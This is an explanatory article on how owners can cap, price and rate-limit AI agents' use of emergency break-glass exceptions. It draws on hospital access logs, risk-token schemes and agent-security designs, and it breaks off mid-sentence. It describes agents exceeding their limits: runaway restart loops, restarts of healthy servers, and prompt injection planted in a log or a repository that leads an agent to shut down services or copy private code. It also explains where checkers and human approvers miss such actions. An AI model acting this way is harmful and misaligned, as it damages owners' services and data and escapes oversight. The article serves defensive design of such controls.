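# Budgets and rate limits on AI agents' use of emergency exceptions

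## What is an emergency exception, and why limit how often an AI agent may use it?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other software, for example by reading data, running commands or changing settings. The agent's owner, the person or organisation responsible for it, decides in advance what it may do without asking anyone. These permissions are the agent's normal limits. Going beyond them usually requires a person's approval, which may take too long in an emergency. The owner can therefore also grant an emergency exception, which is a right, arranged in advance, to exceed the normal limits when waiting for approval would be too slow. In computing, this is usually called break-glass access, after fire alarms kept behind a pane of glass. Each use of the exception is called an invocation.

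A hypothetical agent keeps an online service running and may restart at most five servers an hour. In an emergency it may lift that limit for 30 minutes, and it meets an average of two genuine emergencies every 30 days. Suppose a faulty update freezes forty servers at 3 a.m. Under its normal limit, the agent needs more than seven hours to restart them all. With the exception, it can finish before the on-call engineer is ready to respond. The normal limit is low because a restart interrupts whatever the server was doing, and an agent that has misdiagnosed the fault can bring down a healthy service by restarting it.

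Even well-written normal limits can't anticipate every situation, a problem hospitals have dealt with for longer than operators of AI agents have. Lillian Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), starts from the observation that care is often unpredictable and hard to map onto strict rules about who may open which patient record, so clinicians need a way round the rules in a crisis. In *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013) argue in economic terms that the administrator who writes the rules knows less about the task than the employee doing it, and that any fixed policy can at best approximate what the work requires. Similarly, the owner of the service agent, who chose "five an hour" months ago, knew less about the current situation than the agent now dealing with forty frozen servers. The comparison with hospitals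 is weaker on trust, because a doctor allowed to override the rules is a trained professional with a career to lose, and an agent offers no equivalent.

### Conditions on one use, limits on all uses

Owners can attach conditions to each use of an emergency exception. The agent may invoke the exception only when a specified trigger occurs, for instance when a fifth of the servers have stopped responding. The extra permission ends automatically after a time limit (here, 30 minutes), an arrangement known as a lease. A log records what the agent did, and a person reviews it afterwards.

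These requirements apply to each invocation but don't limit the number of invocations. An agent could avoid the five-server limit indefinitely by invoking the exception again whenever the lease runs out, which would take 48 invocations a day, or 1,440 in 30 days. Each one could have a valid trigger, expire on time and be fully logged.

Limits on an agent's combined use of emergency exceptions restrict the number of uses. A budget is a total allowance of emergency exceptions that shrinks with each use, or invocation. The charge is the amount an invocation deducts from the budget, and it may be fixed or rise with the risk of the action. Exhaustion occurs when too little of the budget remains for another invocation. A cap is the largest number or amount allowed in a stated period, such as four invocations in 30 days. A rate limit restricts how quickly invocations may follow one another, for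 example by requiring two hours between them. An alert threshold is a level or pace of use at which a person is notified, whether or not anything stops the agent.

The cap and the rate limit catch different patterns. With an illustrative cap of four invocations and a two-hour rate limit, four invocations back to back on one evening stay within the cap but break the rate limit. An agent that invokes the exception every twelve hours never breaks the rate limit, but it reaches the cap within two days. Without the cap, it would make sixty invocations in 30 days, against an expected two genuine emergencies.

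### The hospital where the exception became routine

The clearest example of how badly conditions on individual uses can fail comes from Norway. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined access logs from a hospital's electronic patient record system. The system based access on an employee's role, but staff could state a reason and use an exception when they had a need that the roles did not foresee. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that staff used this access too often and too widely for it to count as an exception.

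Salim and colleagues report that 74% of staff in the study had the right to use the exception. Staff made 17% of all record accesses through it, and 54% of the active records opened in a one-month period were opened that way at least once. The share of records is higher than the share of accesses because many people open the same record many times, and a single exceptional access is enough to include that record in the 54%.

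Accounts differ on the details. Salim and colleagues describe eight Norwegian hospitals, while Rostad and Edsberg refer in their abstract to "a hospital EPR system" (electronic patient record). Both may be right, since one system can serve several hospitals. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), reporting on the conference talk in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, identify the product as Siemens DocuLive and put exceptions at about 25% of accesses, concentrated in certain wards. The gap between 17% and 25% remains unexplained. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. That study may independently confirm the 54% figure, or it may draw on the same logs. On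 any of these figures, staff routinely used the exception to open records.

Rostad and Edsberg found it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, partly because of its size and partly because the reasons recorded in it were pre-defined or uninformative. A reviewer can't read all of such a log or tell which entries deserve reading. Salim and colleagues conclude that staff who misuse their access, maliciously or accidentally, are unlikely to be held accountable.

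The problem persisted after the study. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen), describes a 2014 examination of four hospital trusts. All four had written procedures requiring routine checks of the logs, but none carried out such checks systematically on its own initiative, and the few checks they made mostly followed a patient's request. The record systems accepted any word or character as the reason for an exceptional access. At one trust, an employee's use of the exception also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours, including people with no part in the patient's care. The auditors judged that it would be almost a matter of chance if a trust discovered snooping. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis based on a survey of users and administrators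 and on reports from a hospital database, also found extensive use of exceptions and long logs that nobody followed up systematically.

Hystad's respondents needed the exceptions to keep patients safe because the ordinary rules fitted the course of treatment poorly, so this evidence should not be read as showing mass abuse. Rostad and Edsberg treated the informative reasons in the log as a starting point for meeting the same needs without an exception. A low cap at that hospital in 2006 would have kept clinicians from records they needed. The evidence supports only the claim that, if nobody limits total use, an exception can become the normal route and the review meant to prevent misuse stops working. A cap does not necessarily fix badly set normal limits, but an owner whose agent reaches its cap month after month has good reason to ask whether five servers an hour is the right normal limit.

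Only some of this applies to the service agent. Two genuine emergencies in 30 days produce two logs, which an engineer can read carefully. Review is feasible as long as the number of invocations stays near two, and a limit on the total can keep it there. Denying the exception also does less harm here than on a hospital ward, because the agent can still restart five servers an hour, whereas a clinician who cannot open the record may have no information to act on. However, an agent whose normal limits allow no useful action in a crisis is closer to the clinician's position.

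### What is different about an AI agent

The plainest difference between an agent and a human engineer is speed. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) is a security design for agents that manage applications on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers. It describes an agent that keeps restarting a program whose failures come from a database elsewhere, and each restart makes the incident worse. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops like this the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker. If such an agent had an emergency exception, the trigger condition could genuinely be met every half hour. An engineer doing the same thing by hand would get tired or start to doubt the diagnosis. If the fault began at midnight and the owner read the log at eight in the morning, the agent could have used the exception sixteen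 times.

An owner can run many copies of the same agent, and agents can start sub-agents to do part of a task, which multiplies the number of invocations again. Ten copies with a cap of four each can invoke the exception forty times in total, although the owner may have intended only four. Delegation also makes it harder to tell who authorised what. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, on the company's coding agent, explains that a sub-agent receives the instruction from the agent above it where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the agent hands it over.

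Hostile text is another reason to limit emergency exceptions. Agents do not reliably separate instructions from the data they read, and an agent that looks after servers reads a lot of text that outsiders can write. In one of Podala Narasimha's attack scenarios, someone who controls a single program writes a line into its log telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by shutting down every copy of the checkout service. An emergency exception makes such an attack easier, because the attacker only has to convince the agent that an emergency exists. A limit based on a count of past uses still works when the agent's judgement fails, provided the agent cannot alter the counter, whereas a trigger that depends on that judgement fails with it.

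Experience with coding agents gives little reason to think that asking a person to approve each invocation, quickly, on a phone, would avoid the problem. Claude Code originally asked its user by default before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97% for August 2026. These rates prove little by themselves, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But the same article describes a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

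The exact level may not hold for an engineer guarding her own service, because the testers had no project of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for automating approvals. The decline with repetition is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to keep invocations scarce, because reviewing an emergency afterward depends on the same human attention as approving an action beforehand. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people do pay attention when a request seems worth a decision.

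An automatic approver doesn't remove the need for a limit either. Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, auto mode, uses a second model to check each action that might do damage, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. On a harder set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the version described in Anthropic's earlier article missed 17%. If a checker with that miss rate reviewed requests for the emergency exception, and each unjustified request were an independent trial, the chance of approving at least one of n unjustified requests would be 1 − 0.83ⁿ, or about 43% for three requests and 84% for ten. Independence is a rough assumption because repeated requests from one agent will resemble each other, so the true figures could be lower. Even with a better checker, only a limit on the total number of exceptions caps how many can be approved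 by mistake.

### What platforms and guidance limit in late 2026

Limits on agents are common, but most of them don't count emergency exceptions. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services publishes design guidance for agent systems. Its *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets for each reasoning cycle, task and day, checked before the agent acts. It also recommends capping the number of tool calls (uses of outside software) in a session and gradually slowing the agent as its daily budget nears its end. These limits are meant to contain cost, much of which comes from tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge. A cost budget is a poor measure of how much emergency power an agent uses, because an agent that lifts its restart limit and restarts two hundred servers may use very few tokens.

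Podala Narasimha's design comes closer to the service agent. It gives each agent and session a budget for tool calls, tokens, spending and changes made within a time window. A circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off, halts the agent and hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the signal that triggered the repair. These are sensible ways to stop a runaway loop, though Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well they work. But the design has no emergency exception to count. Disruptive changes to a live service wait for approval, and in the worked example an on-call engineer approves a restart before it happens. The limit on changes per time window is a normal limit, like "five servers an hour". An emergency exception exists to suspend such limits, so they cannot also restrain the exception.

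When Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, Anthropic ends the process. This rule counts only blocked actions, so an agent could invoke an emergency exception fifty times without triggering it if the checker approved each use.

Current guidance also uses the term "break-glass", but with a different meaning. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers how people take over by hand when agents fail. It recommends clear triggers, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, along with quarterly walk-throughs and full drills twice a year. This emergency power belongs to human operators rather than agents, and the guidance does not limit how often they may use it.

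None of these documents caps emergency exceptions themselves. Some organisations, including Cloudflare, count overrides, but counting doesn't stop anything until someone attaches a consequence to the count. An owner who wants to cap the service agent's invocations has to add the limit. They can apply the AWS cost guidance by placing it outside the agent's own control loop, so that nobody can persuade the agent to exceed it.

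## What should an invocation cost?

An owner who wants to limit emergency exceptions must first choose a unit. The earlier example, a cap of four invocations in 30 days, counts uses. A budget could instead count minutes of extra permission, the amount by which the agent exceeds its normal limit, or the harm its actions could do. The choice of unit determines which behaviour uses up the budget fastest.

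### Four units compared

Suppose each healthy server is handling twenty customers' orders, and restarting the server destroys those orders. A frozen server has already lost its orders. The agent invokes the exception three times. The first time, it correctly restarts forty frozen servers and gives up the extra permission after ten minutes. The second time, it mistakes a database fault for a server fault and restarts forty healthy servers, again in ten minutes. The third time, it makes the same mistake but keeps the exception open for the full thirty minutes and restarts four hundred healthy servers.

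| Unit | Forty frozen servers | Forty healthy servers | Four hundred healthy servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes of extra permission | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Restarts above the limit of five | 35 | 35 | 395 |
| Orders lost | 0 | 800 | 8,000 |

A plain count treats all three the same. A budget of four invocations would allow four of the most harmful kind, losing 32,000 orders in total, and then block a fifth that harmed nobody. The agent can also get around a limit on the number of uses by doing more within each one. A second invocation uses a quarter of the budget, but extending the first uses nothing extra. An agent that is only trying to save its budget therefore has reason to hold the exception open and restart anything that looks doubtful.

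Charging by the minute gives the agent a reason to end the lease early, which also shortens the time in which planted text could exploit the extra permission. But it restrains a person typing commands far more than software that can order four hundred restarts in one minute. Charging for restarts above the normal limit accounts for that difference. The third invocation then uses about eleven times as much of the budget as the second, though this method still can't distinguish the first invocation from the second.

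Only a charge based on harm can do that, and it may use expected or worst-case harm. If the agent has a 5% chance of misdiagnosing the fault, restarting forty apparently frozen servers would lose 40 orders in expectation and 800 in the worst case. Expected harm is the better guide to average losses, but it requires an estimate of the chance of misdiagnosis. If that estimate comes from the agent's own confidence, the charge for acting on a wrong diagnosis is lowest when the agent is most certain of it.

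A worst-case charge doesn't require estimating a probability. But the exception lifts the restart limit altogether, so the worst case is always a restart of every server, and every invocation is again charged the same amount. The owner can avoid this by making the agent request a bounded exception, such as "up to forty servers", and charging for forty.

Counting invocations is still useful for limiting review work, since an engineer has to review each one, however small. Thirty invocations of one extra restart each would do little harm but fill her week. To account for both review work and harm, the budget can charge a fixed amount for each invocation plus an amount that grows with the harm the agent could do.

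### From risk tokens to risk markets

Counting access against a budget according to its risk goes back at least to a proposal about secret documents. JASON, a scientific panel that advises the US Department of Defense, studied the classification system in 2004 and concluded that it was broken. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government to decide how much loss it could tolerate, such as a certain number of secret documents a year, and then share information more widely until the risk reached that level. The tolerable loss had to be above zero because every operation carries some risk.

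The panel's example of a unit was a token equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the reason for specifying a screen, which is that showing someone a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than handing over a paper copy. The token specifies the number of documents, the time, the form of access and the kind of reader, which a simple count of accesses leaves open. A comparable token for the service agent might be the risk of restarting one unresponsive server during a quiet hour.

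JASON's advice to use the whole risk allowance does not apply to emergency exceptions, because they are useful only in an emergency, while shared information can be useful every day.

*Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that JASON had offered no mathematical way to calculate a token's value, and proposed one. In traditional multi-level security, documents have sensitivity levels, people have clearance levels, and the computer refuses anyone whose clearance is too low. The paper replaced this yes-or-no decision with a scale of risk, defined as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage.

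The risk scale has two boundaries. The system allows access freely below the lower one and refuses it above the upper one. In between, the user can spend from a personal line of risk credit to gain access, and the system deducts the difference between the risk of the access and the lower boundary. With boundaries at 10 and 50, an access with a risk of 30 uses 20 units of credit, and the system refuses an access with a risk of 60 regardless of how much credit the user has.

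The upper boundary is worth copying, because an owner may want some actions, such as deleting the customer database, to be unavailable however much budget the agent has. The free zone below the lower boundary is more dangerous when the user is an agent. Three accesses with a risk of 10 each cost nothing, although together they carry as much risk as the single access that costs 20. Software can easily split a job into hundreds of small steps, so the owner should charge in full for everything the agent does under the exception.

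*Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007) describes a system in which employees can buy and sell the tokens. The system quotes a price before each access. The employee can pay it, ask for a less risky form of access, or bid for more tokens from colleagues. Security officers limit the total risk by controlling how many tokens exist.

In a simulation, employees used about 90% of the permitted risk under the market, compared with about 15% when management handed out fixed shares. Under fixed shares, some employees had too few tokens to buy anything while others had tokens left over. The size of this gap depends on distributions of risk, damage and benefit that Molloy and colleagues invented because they had no real data on breaches.

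A single service agent has nobody to trade with. The market also relies on adjusting employees' pay so that selfish people bid honestly, and an agent has no salary. The quoted price is more useful. If an agent learns before acting that forty restarts will use a third of its budget, it can ask for ten instead.

### A higher price for unassigned permissions

The IBM credit scheme charges only for exceptional access. Salim and colleagues charge for ordinary work as well. They build on role-based access control, as used at the Norwegian hospital. In their budget-aware version, the roles determine what a permission costs the user, and the remaining budget determines whether the user can have it. If c is the base price of a task, then:

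- price = c, if one of the user's roles includes the task;
- price = φ × c, if none does, where the multiplier φ is greater than 1.

The base price starts from the worst-case cost, regardless of the employee's intentions. If a hospital would pay a fine of 2 for each leaked record, the worst-case cost is 20 for a query that returns up to ten records and 200 for one that returns a table of 100 records.

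Salim and colleagues then add a surcharge for using an unnecessarily powerful role. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they set the cost of a task at c = C + W/C − 1, where C is the task's worst-case cost and W is the sum of the worst-case costs of all tasks in the role. A task with a C of 10 costs 10 through a role containing only that task, and 11 through a role whose tasks total 20. However, the surcharge's size relative to C depends on the choice of units. If the hospital counted in cents instead of dollars, C would rise to 1,000 while the surcharge stayed at 1. The service agent's owner can leave the surcharge out.

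The user's budget is the sum of λ × c over all the tasks in the user's roles, where λ is the number of times the job should require each task during the period. Consider an employee whose job requires one task 20 times a week, at an ordinary price of 10. Her weekly budget is 200. With a multiplier of 5, each exception costs 50, and four of them empty the budget. (The paper's own example contains a slip: at a price of 11, a budget of 200 pays for 18 uses of a task, not 15.)

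Those four exceptions would leave her no budget for ordinary work. After fifteen ordinary tasks she has 50 left, enough for one exception, and after a full week's work she has nothing left. If monitoring suggests a probability β that a user is malicious, Salim and colleagues multiply the user's budget by 1 − β. A β of 0.25 would reduce her budget to 150, enough for three exceptions.

When exceptions and ordinary tasks have the same base price, the budget covers at most λ/φ exceptions, here 20/5 = 4. People with more routine work can therefore use more exceptions. An employee who must move 1,000 records to a new system would receive a budget of 10,000, enough for 200 exceptions, and the owner would need a multiplier of 250 to limit her to four. Salim and colleagues introduced the multiplier with such an employee in mind, but a single multiplier for everyone does not solve the problem.

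The service agent should therefore have an emergency budget separate from any budget for routine work. Otherwise, a quiet week would leave room for needless exceptions, and a week of many small faults could leave nothing for a large one later. Even with a separate budget, four exceptions a week would add up to about 17 in 30 days, compared with two genuine emergencies.

The multiplier can still be useful within the emergency budget. Salim and colleagues suggest that a doctor who opens the records of a patient's parents to look for a genetic cause should use much less extra budget than a finance manager who opens the same records. Similarly, an additional restart could have a low multiplier because it is close to the service agent's normal work, while a change to the firewall could have a high one. An infinite multiplier prohibits an action. Salim and colleagues did not test the scheme on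 users and leave open whether a limited budget would change people's choices.

### Charging for what cannot be undone

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a budget for military AI agents that counts irreversibility. Every use of a tool has a score from 0 to 1. A database query that changes nothing scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score reflects how far people can undo the effects, how much the action touches, and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. The system keeps a running total:

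I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

Here ι(a) is the score of action a. When the total reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show its planned actions in advance, with the total they would produce. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5.0 each and a shared budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the drones cannot all use their full budgets.

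The running total is meant to catch a series of minor, individually authorised steps that together commit the owner to something irreversible. It also lets a system stop an agent partway through an invocation. Suppose restarting a frozen server adds 0.01 to the total and restarting a healthy one adds 0.05. Restarting forty frozen servers adds 0.4, and restarting forty healthy ones adds 2. With a budget of 5, the agent that set out to restart four hundred healthy servers would have to pause after a hundred, having destroyed 2,000 orders instead of 8,000. A system that deducts from the budget only at the start of an invocation would not have interrupted it.

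Sahoo's rule compares the total with the budget after each action, so an agent at 4.9 could still take an action that scores 1 and finish at 5.9. Checking the projected total before each action would prevent this. A more basic limitation is that no action can score above 1. Deleting one customer's account and deleting the entire customer database may both be impossible to undo, so their scores would be close. Irreversibility also differs from harm, because the owner can reverse an hour-long outage completely and still lose an hour's sales. Sahoo reports no measured scores and says that the framework's metrics need calibration against evidence.

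### Who should set the price?

None of these schemes lets the user decide how much of the budget an invocation uses. Salim and colleagues assign that decision to an administrator, and Molloy and colleagues assign it to security officers, whom they assume to be honest. In Sahoo's scheme, developers build the scoring into the agent, procurement agencies check that the scores are accurate and that nothing can bypass the budget, and the commander chooses the size of the budget for each mission.

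An AI agent should not set the cost of its own invocations, because the mistake that makes an action dangerous would also lead the agent to set that cost too low. An agent that mistakes forty healthy servers for frozen ones would honestly report that restarting them is harmless. An attacker who plants text in a log to fake an emergency could also write that the response carries no risk. The low cost would then reinforce the agent's error instead of restraining the agent.

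The agent knows more about the current situation than the owner, but this mainly helps it judge whether an exception is needed. The agent can judge whether an emergency justifies spending 50 units, while the owner decides in advance what 50 units buy. A separate program can apply the owner's price list, using the monitoring system's data on each server instead of the agent's description. The resulting price is only as reliable as the monitoring data.

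The owner must also decide whether the agent may see the prices. Salim and colleagues expect visible prices to prevent some careless mistakes. In their example, a nurse about to email patient records sees that sending them unencrypted costs more. But they warn that a high price on a celebrity's record could attract curious staff. A price list visible to the service agent would show it which actions are most dangerous, and anyone who extracted the list would learn which systems matter most to the owner.

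### Are the prices arbitrary?

Nobody can measure the probability that an agent will misdiagnose the next fault, so any charge based on expected harm is partly a guess. *A Framework for Risk Assessment in Access Control Systems* shows that risk estimates for access requests depend on the method an organisation uses to assess threats. Two careful owners could therefore charge quite different amounts for the same restart.

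Cheng and colleagues accept that their probabilities are guesses, but reply that every access policy is a guess about the future. The service agent's limit of five restarts an hour is also a guess. Cheng and colleagues require only that the probabilities be in the right order, so that an access more likely to end in misuse always gets a higher probability.

Their formula for the probability of a deliberate leak first calculates a temptation index, a^(o − s)/(m − o), where o is the document's sensitivity level, s is the reader's clearance level, a is a number greater than 1, and m is a sensitivity at which no machine should make the decision. It then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the index into a probability, and the administrator chooses the index value at which that probability is 50%.

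With a = 10 and m = 5, a document at level 3 is worth 10³ = 1,000, and the index is 0.5 for a reader cleared to level 3 and 5 for a reader cleared to level 2. If the midpoint is 5 and the steepness is 1, the probabilities are about 1.1% and 50%, so the risks are 11 and 500. Raising the midpoint to 6 lowers the risks to about 4 and 269. The second reader is still the greater risk, but if each access uses up budget equal to its full risk, a budget of 1,000 now allows that reader three accesses instead of two.

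A sound ranking is enough for an agent to choose the safer of two remedies, or for a reviewer to decide which invocation to read first. A budget needs numerical charges because it adds them together. A ranking can't determine whether a hundred restarts should use as much of the budget as one deleted disk.

Molloy and colleagues argue that a limit on tokens still holds when the risk estimates are inaccurate. It does limit the tokens spent, but the harm those tokens permit depends on the size of the error. Suppose an owner prices actions in lost orders, and every price is at least a third of the true harm. A budget of 200 then limits the harm to 600 orders. If one action is priced at a hundredth of its true harm, the same budget could allow a loss of 20,000 orders, and more if several agents have their own budgets. Finding badly underpriced actions is therefore more urgent than refining the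 other prices. If the owner can't estimate an action's harm at all, refusing the action is safer than guessing its price.

The objection also applies to a plain count, which charges every invocation the same amount. The owner of the service agent already knows that invocations on frozen and healthy servers should be charged differently. She could begin with a few broad classes of action, set a charge for each in orders lost, and correct the charges after each review. At two genuine emergencies every 30 days, she will have only about 24 cases a year to learn from, too few to set charges for many narrow classes.

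## How does the allowance run down and refill?

How often the agent can use the exception depends on how much each use deducts from the budget and when the budget refills. Two budgets with the same monthly average can allow very different bursts of use. In the comparisons below, each use deducts one unit.

### Calendar months and rolling windows

The simplest rule restores the whole budget on a fixed date. Suppose the owner allows the service agent six invocations per calendar month, three times the number of emergencies she expects. The agent can use six on 31 January and six more on 1 February, which makes twelve in two days. An agent stuck in a restart loop could do this in six hours, three on each side of midnight, because each exception lasts 30 minutes. Around a 28-day February, it could make eighteen invocations in 30 days, with six on 31 January, six during February and six on 1 March.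 The reset also cancels unused invocations, which may encourage the agent to use them late in the month.

With a rolling window, whenever the agent asks for an exception, the system counts how many it has used in the past 30 days. Each use stops counting after 30 days, so there is no fixed reset date, and a cap of six means six in any 30-day period. The agent can still use all six within three hours, which leaves it with none for about a month, even if the servers have another emergency.

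An owner can combine time windows of different lengths. In *AESP*, Wang (2026) describes a payment system for AI agents that limits spending over the past 24 hours, the past seven days and the calendar month. Wang warns that someone who knows when the permitted hours begin could still queue payments for that moment and spend the rest of the day's budget within seconds.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) states that short windows limit bursts, while long windows limit campaigns. The paper simulates purchasing agents with a budget for unrecoverable losses. When a campaign of purchases was spread over three windows, a budget that reset in each window let 72% of it through. A single budget for the whole period, set at 1.5 times the tolerated loss, did not solve this because it either shut down the work or made no difference.

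### The token bucket

A token bucket refills at a steady rate up to a fixed capacity, so it has no reset date and no month-long gap. The system discards any refill beyond that capacity. Suppose the service agent's bucket holds up to three units and gains one every five days. It then allows a long-run average of six invocations in 30 days, the same as under the cap.

The most the agent can do in any period follows from a short argument. Let C be the capacity, r the refill per day and t the length of the period in days. The bucket holds at most C at the start and gains at most r × t during the period. Since the balance cannot fall below zero, the number of invocations N satisfies:

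N ≤ C + r × t

Over two days the bound is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4, so the agent can make at most three invocations. Over thirty days it is 3 + 6 = 9. The bound holds whenever the period starts, so the agent can't get extra invocations by timing them around the end of a month.

The allowance has to refill gradually to prevent the agent from making more than three invocations in quick succession. If the system instead adds a whole unit at midnight every fifth day, the agent can use three units just before midnight and a fourth just after.

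The bucket's tighter limit can also block invocations in real emergencies. Suppose a faulty update reaches five data centres one after another over a weekend, and the agent needs the exception once in each. A full bucket covers only the first three. The fourth unit arrives five days after the first invocation and the fifth after ten days, whereas either of the six-invocation caps would have allowed all five. In the last two data centres, the agent is back to restarting five servers an hour. A capacity of five would cover this crisis but would also permit five needless invocations in a row, which is a trade-off to settle when choosing the budget size.

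The owner can also set a rolling cap alongside the bucket. With a cap of six invocations in any 30 days, the agent can make at most three in two days and six in 30 days.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period after each use is a token bucket with a capacity of one. A five-day wait refills at the same rate as the bucket above, but the agent has no exception left if a second emergency comes during the wait.

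| Refill rule | Most in two days | Most in 30 days | Longest wait for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six per calendar month | 12 | 18 | 31 days |
| Six in any 30 days | 6 | 6 | 30 days |
| Bucket of three, one unit per five days | 3 | 9 | 5 days |
| Five-day wait after each use | 1 | 7 | 5 days |

If emergencies arrive independently at an average of two every 30 days, the chance that the next one falls within a five-day wait is 1 − e^(−1/3), or about 28%. For a two-hour wait, it is about 0.6%. Both figures are probably too low because real faults tend to cluster. Waiting periods still seem better suited to spacing out invocations over hours, with a separate rule to limit the monthly total.

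International trade law has a waiting period that depends on how long the last exception lasted. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may temporarily restrict imports of a product if a surge in imports seriously injures their own industry. Under Article 7.5 of the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, a country must then wait as long as the restriction lasted, and at least two years, before restricting the same product again. After a restriction of four years, the normal maximum, the country must wait four years.

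Article 7.6 relaxes this for restrictions of 180 days or less. The country may impose another one once a year has passed since it introduced the last, if it has not done so more than twice in the preceding five years. In urgent cases a government may also act before finishing its investigation, but the days that provisional measure is in force count towards the total duration.

A proportional wait would discourage the agent from holding one exception open to save its budget. If the service agent must wait as long as the last exception lasted, with a minimum of two hours, then an exception that the owner extends to six hours is followed by a six-hour wait. The trade rule also applies to each product separately, so a country that has just restricted steel can still restrict shoes. Similarly, if each part of the online service had its own wait, the agent could still deal with an unrelated fault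 in another part. But an agent with a mistaken diagnosis could also use exceptions on one part after another, so the overall budget must still apply.

The comparison is limited because trade injuries develop over months and governments normally investigate before they act. Two hours is too short for the service agent's owner to redesign anything, but an engineer can read the log in that time. Unless someone does, the wait only delays the agent's next mistake.

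### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) combines a token bucket with leases and a charge that rises with repeated requests. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. In the elastic version, an agent starts with a small set of permissions, its normal limits, and can obtain more within a range the owner sets. The scheme covers both routine extensions and emergencies, and its accounting could apply to either.

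A trusted program called the issuer grants each extra permission as a lease, with shorter leases for more powerful permissions. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. An agent may therefore hold read access for up to an hour and write access for up to 20 minutes. The permission ends when the lease expires, when the agent gives it up, or when the budget reaches zero.

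The budget pays for permissions by the minute, whether or not the agent uses them:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is the weight of each extra permission the agent holds. The multiplier s grows as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as reading untrusted text, reading private data, and being able to send information out or change something. With one of these three properties s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer refuses any permission that would add the third, however much allowance is left. A property still counts for the session after the permission has ended, because the agent may still have what it read in memory.

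The factor h makes repeated requests use more of the allowance. It starts at 1, and every earlier request, including refused ones, adds 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes. A second request made six minutes after the first therefore has an h of 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22.

In the worked example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. Each permission uses units for as long as the agent holds it, so between empty and full, the budget changes each minute by 5 minus the total units used in that minute. The issuer refuses a new permission unless the budget could cover the resulting rate of use for ten minutes without a refill. The agent sees these rates before it acts.

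A coding agent is asked at minute 40 to repair a failing build in a public code repository. It first takes read access, which uses 1.5 units a minute, to find the fault. At minute 46 it adds write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and at minute 52 it gives up both. The repair uses 93 units. Taking read and write access for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units and kept write access open more than three times as long.

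Later the same agent summarises issues in another public repository, where someone has planted an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. From minute 92 the agent asks to read one more private repository every minute. It has now combined untrusted text with private data, so s is 3, and h rises from 1.16 for the first repository to 2.97 for the eighth. It starts above 1 because of the build repair some 50 minutes earlier. By the eighth request, the agent's permissions use up 49.3 units of the allowance a minute.

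At minute 100 the budget has roughly 450 units left according to the formulas, but ten minutes of access to nine repositories would use almost 590. The issuer therefore passes the request for the ninth to the owner and combines it with the next 21 requests, so she sees one request for 22 private repositories from an agent that should be summarising issues. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws all eight permissions 42 to 49 minutes early.

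The budget did not stop the theft. At minute 96 the agent tried to publish through a pull request, a proposed change to the public repository, and the issuer refused because a fixed rule prohibits combining access to private data with publishing. It refused a second attempt at minute 125, after the private access had ended, because the session had already read private data. The budget only restricted the agent to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and software can copy a repository in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a fixed prohibition, or approval for each use, where misuse cannot be undone. They present both cases as illustrations, with parameters chosen to show how the model behaves, and leave open whether agents would respond to the costs.

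What the scheme does guarantee is a version of the token-bucket bound. Over any period, the total of weight multiplied by minutes held cannot exceed the starting budget, plus the refill, plus any top-ups from the owner. For the roughly 18 minutes of the attack, that allows 600 + 5 × 18 = 690. The hijacked agent got only about 118, because the multipliers made its permissions expensive. The guarantee holds however the agent behaves, but it depends on four assumptions:

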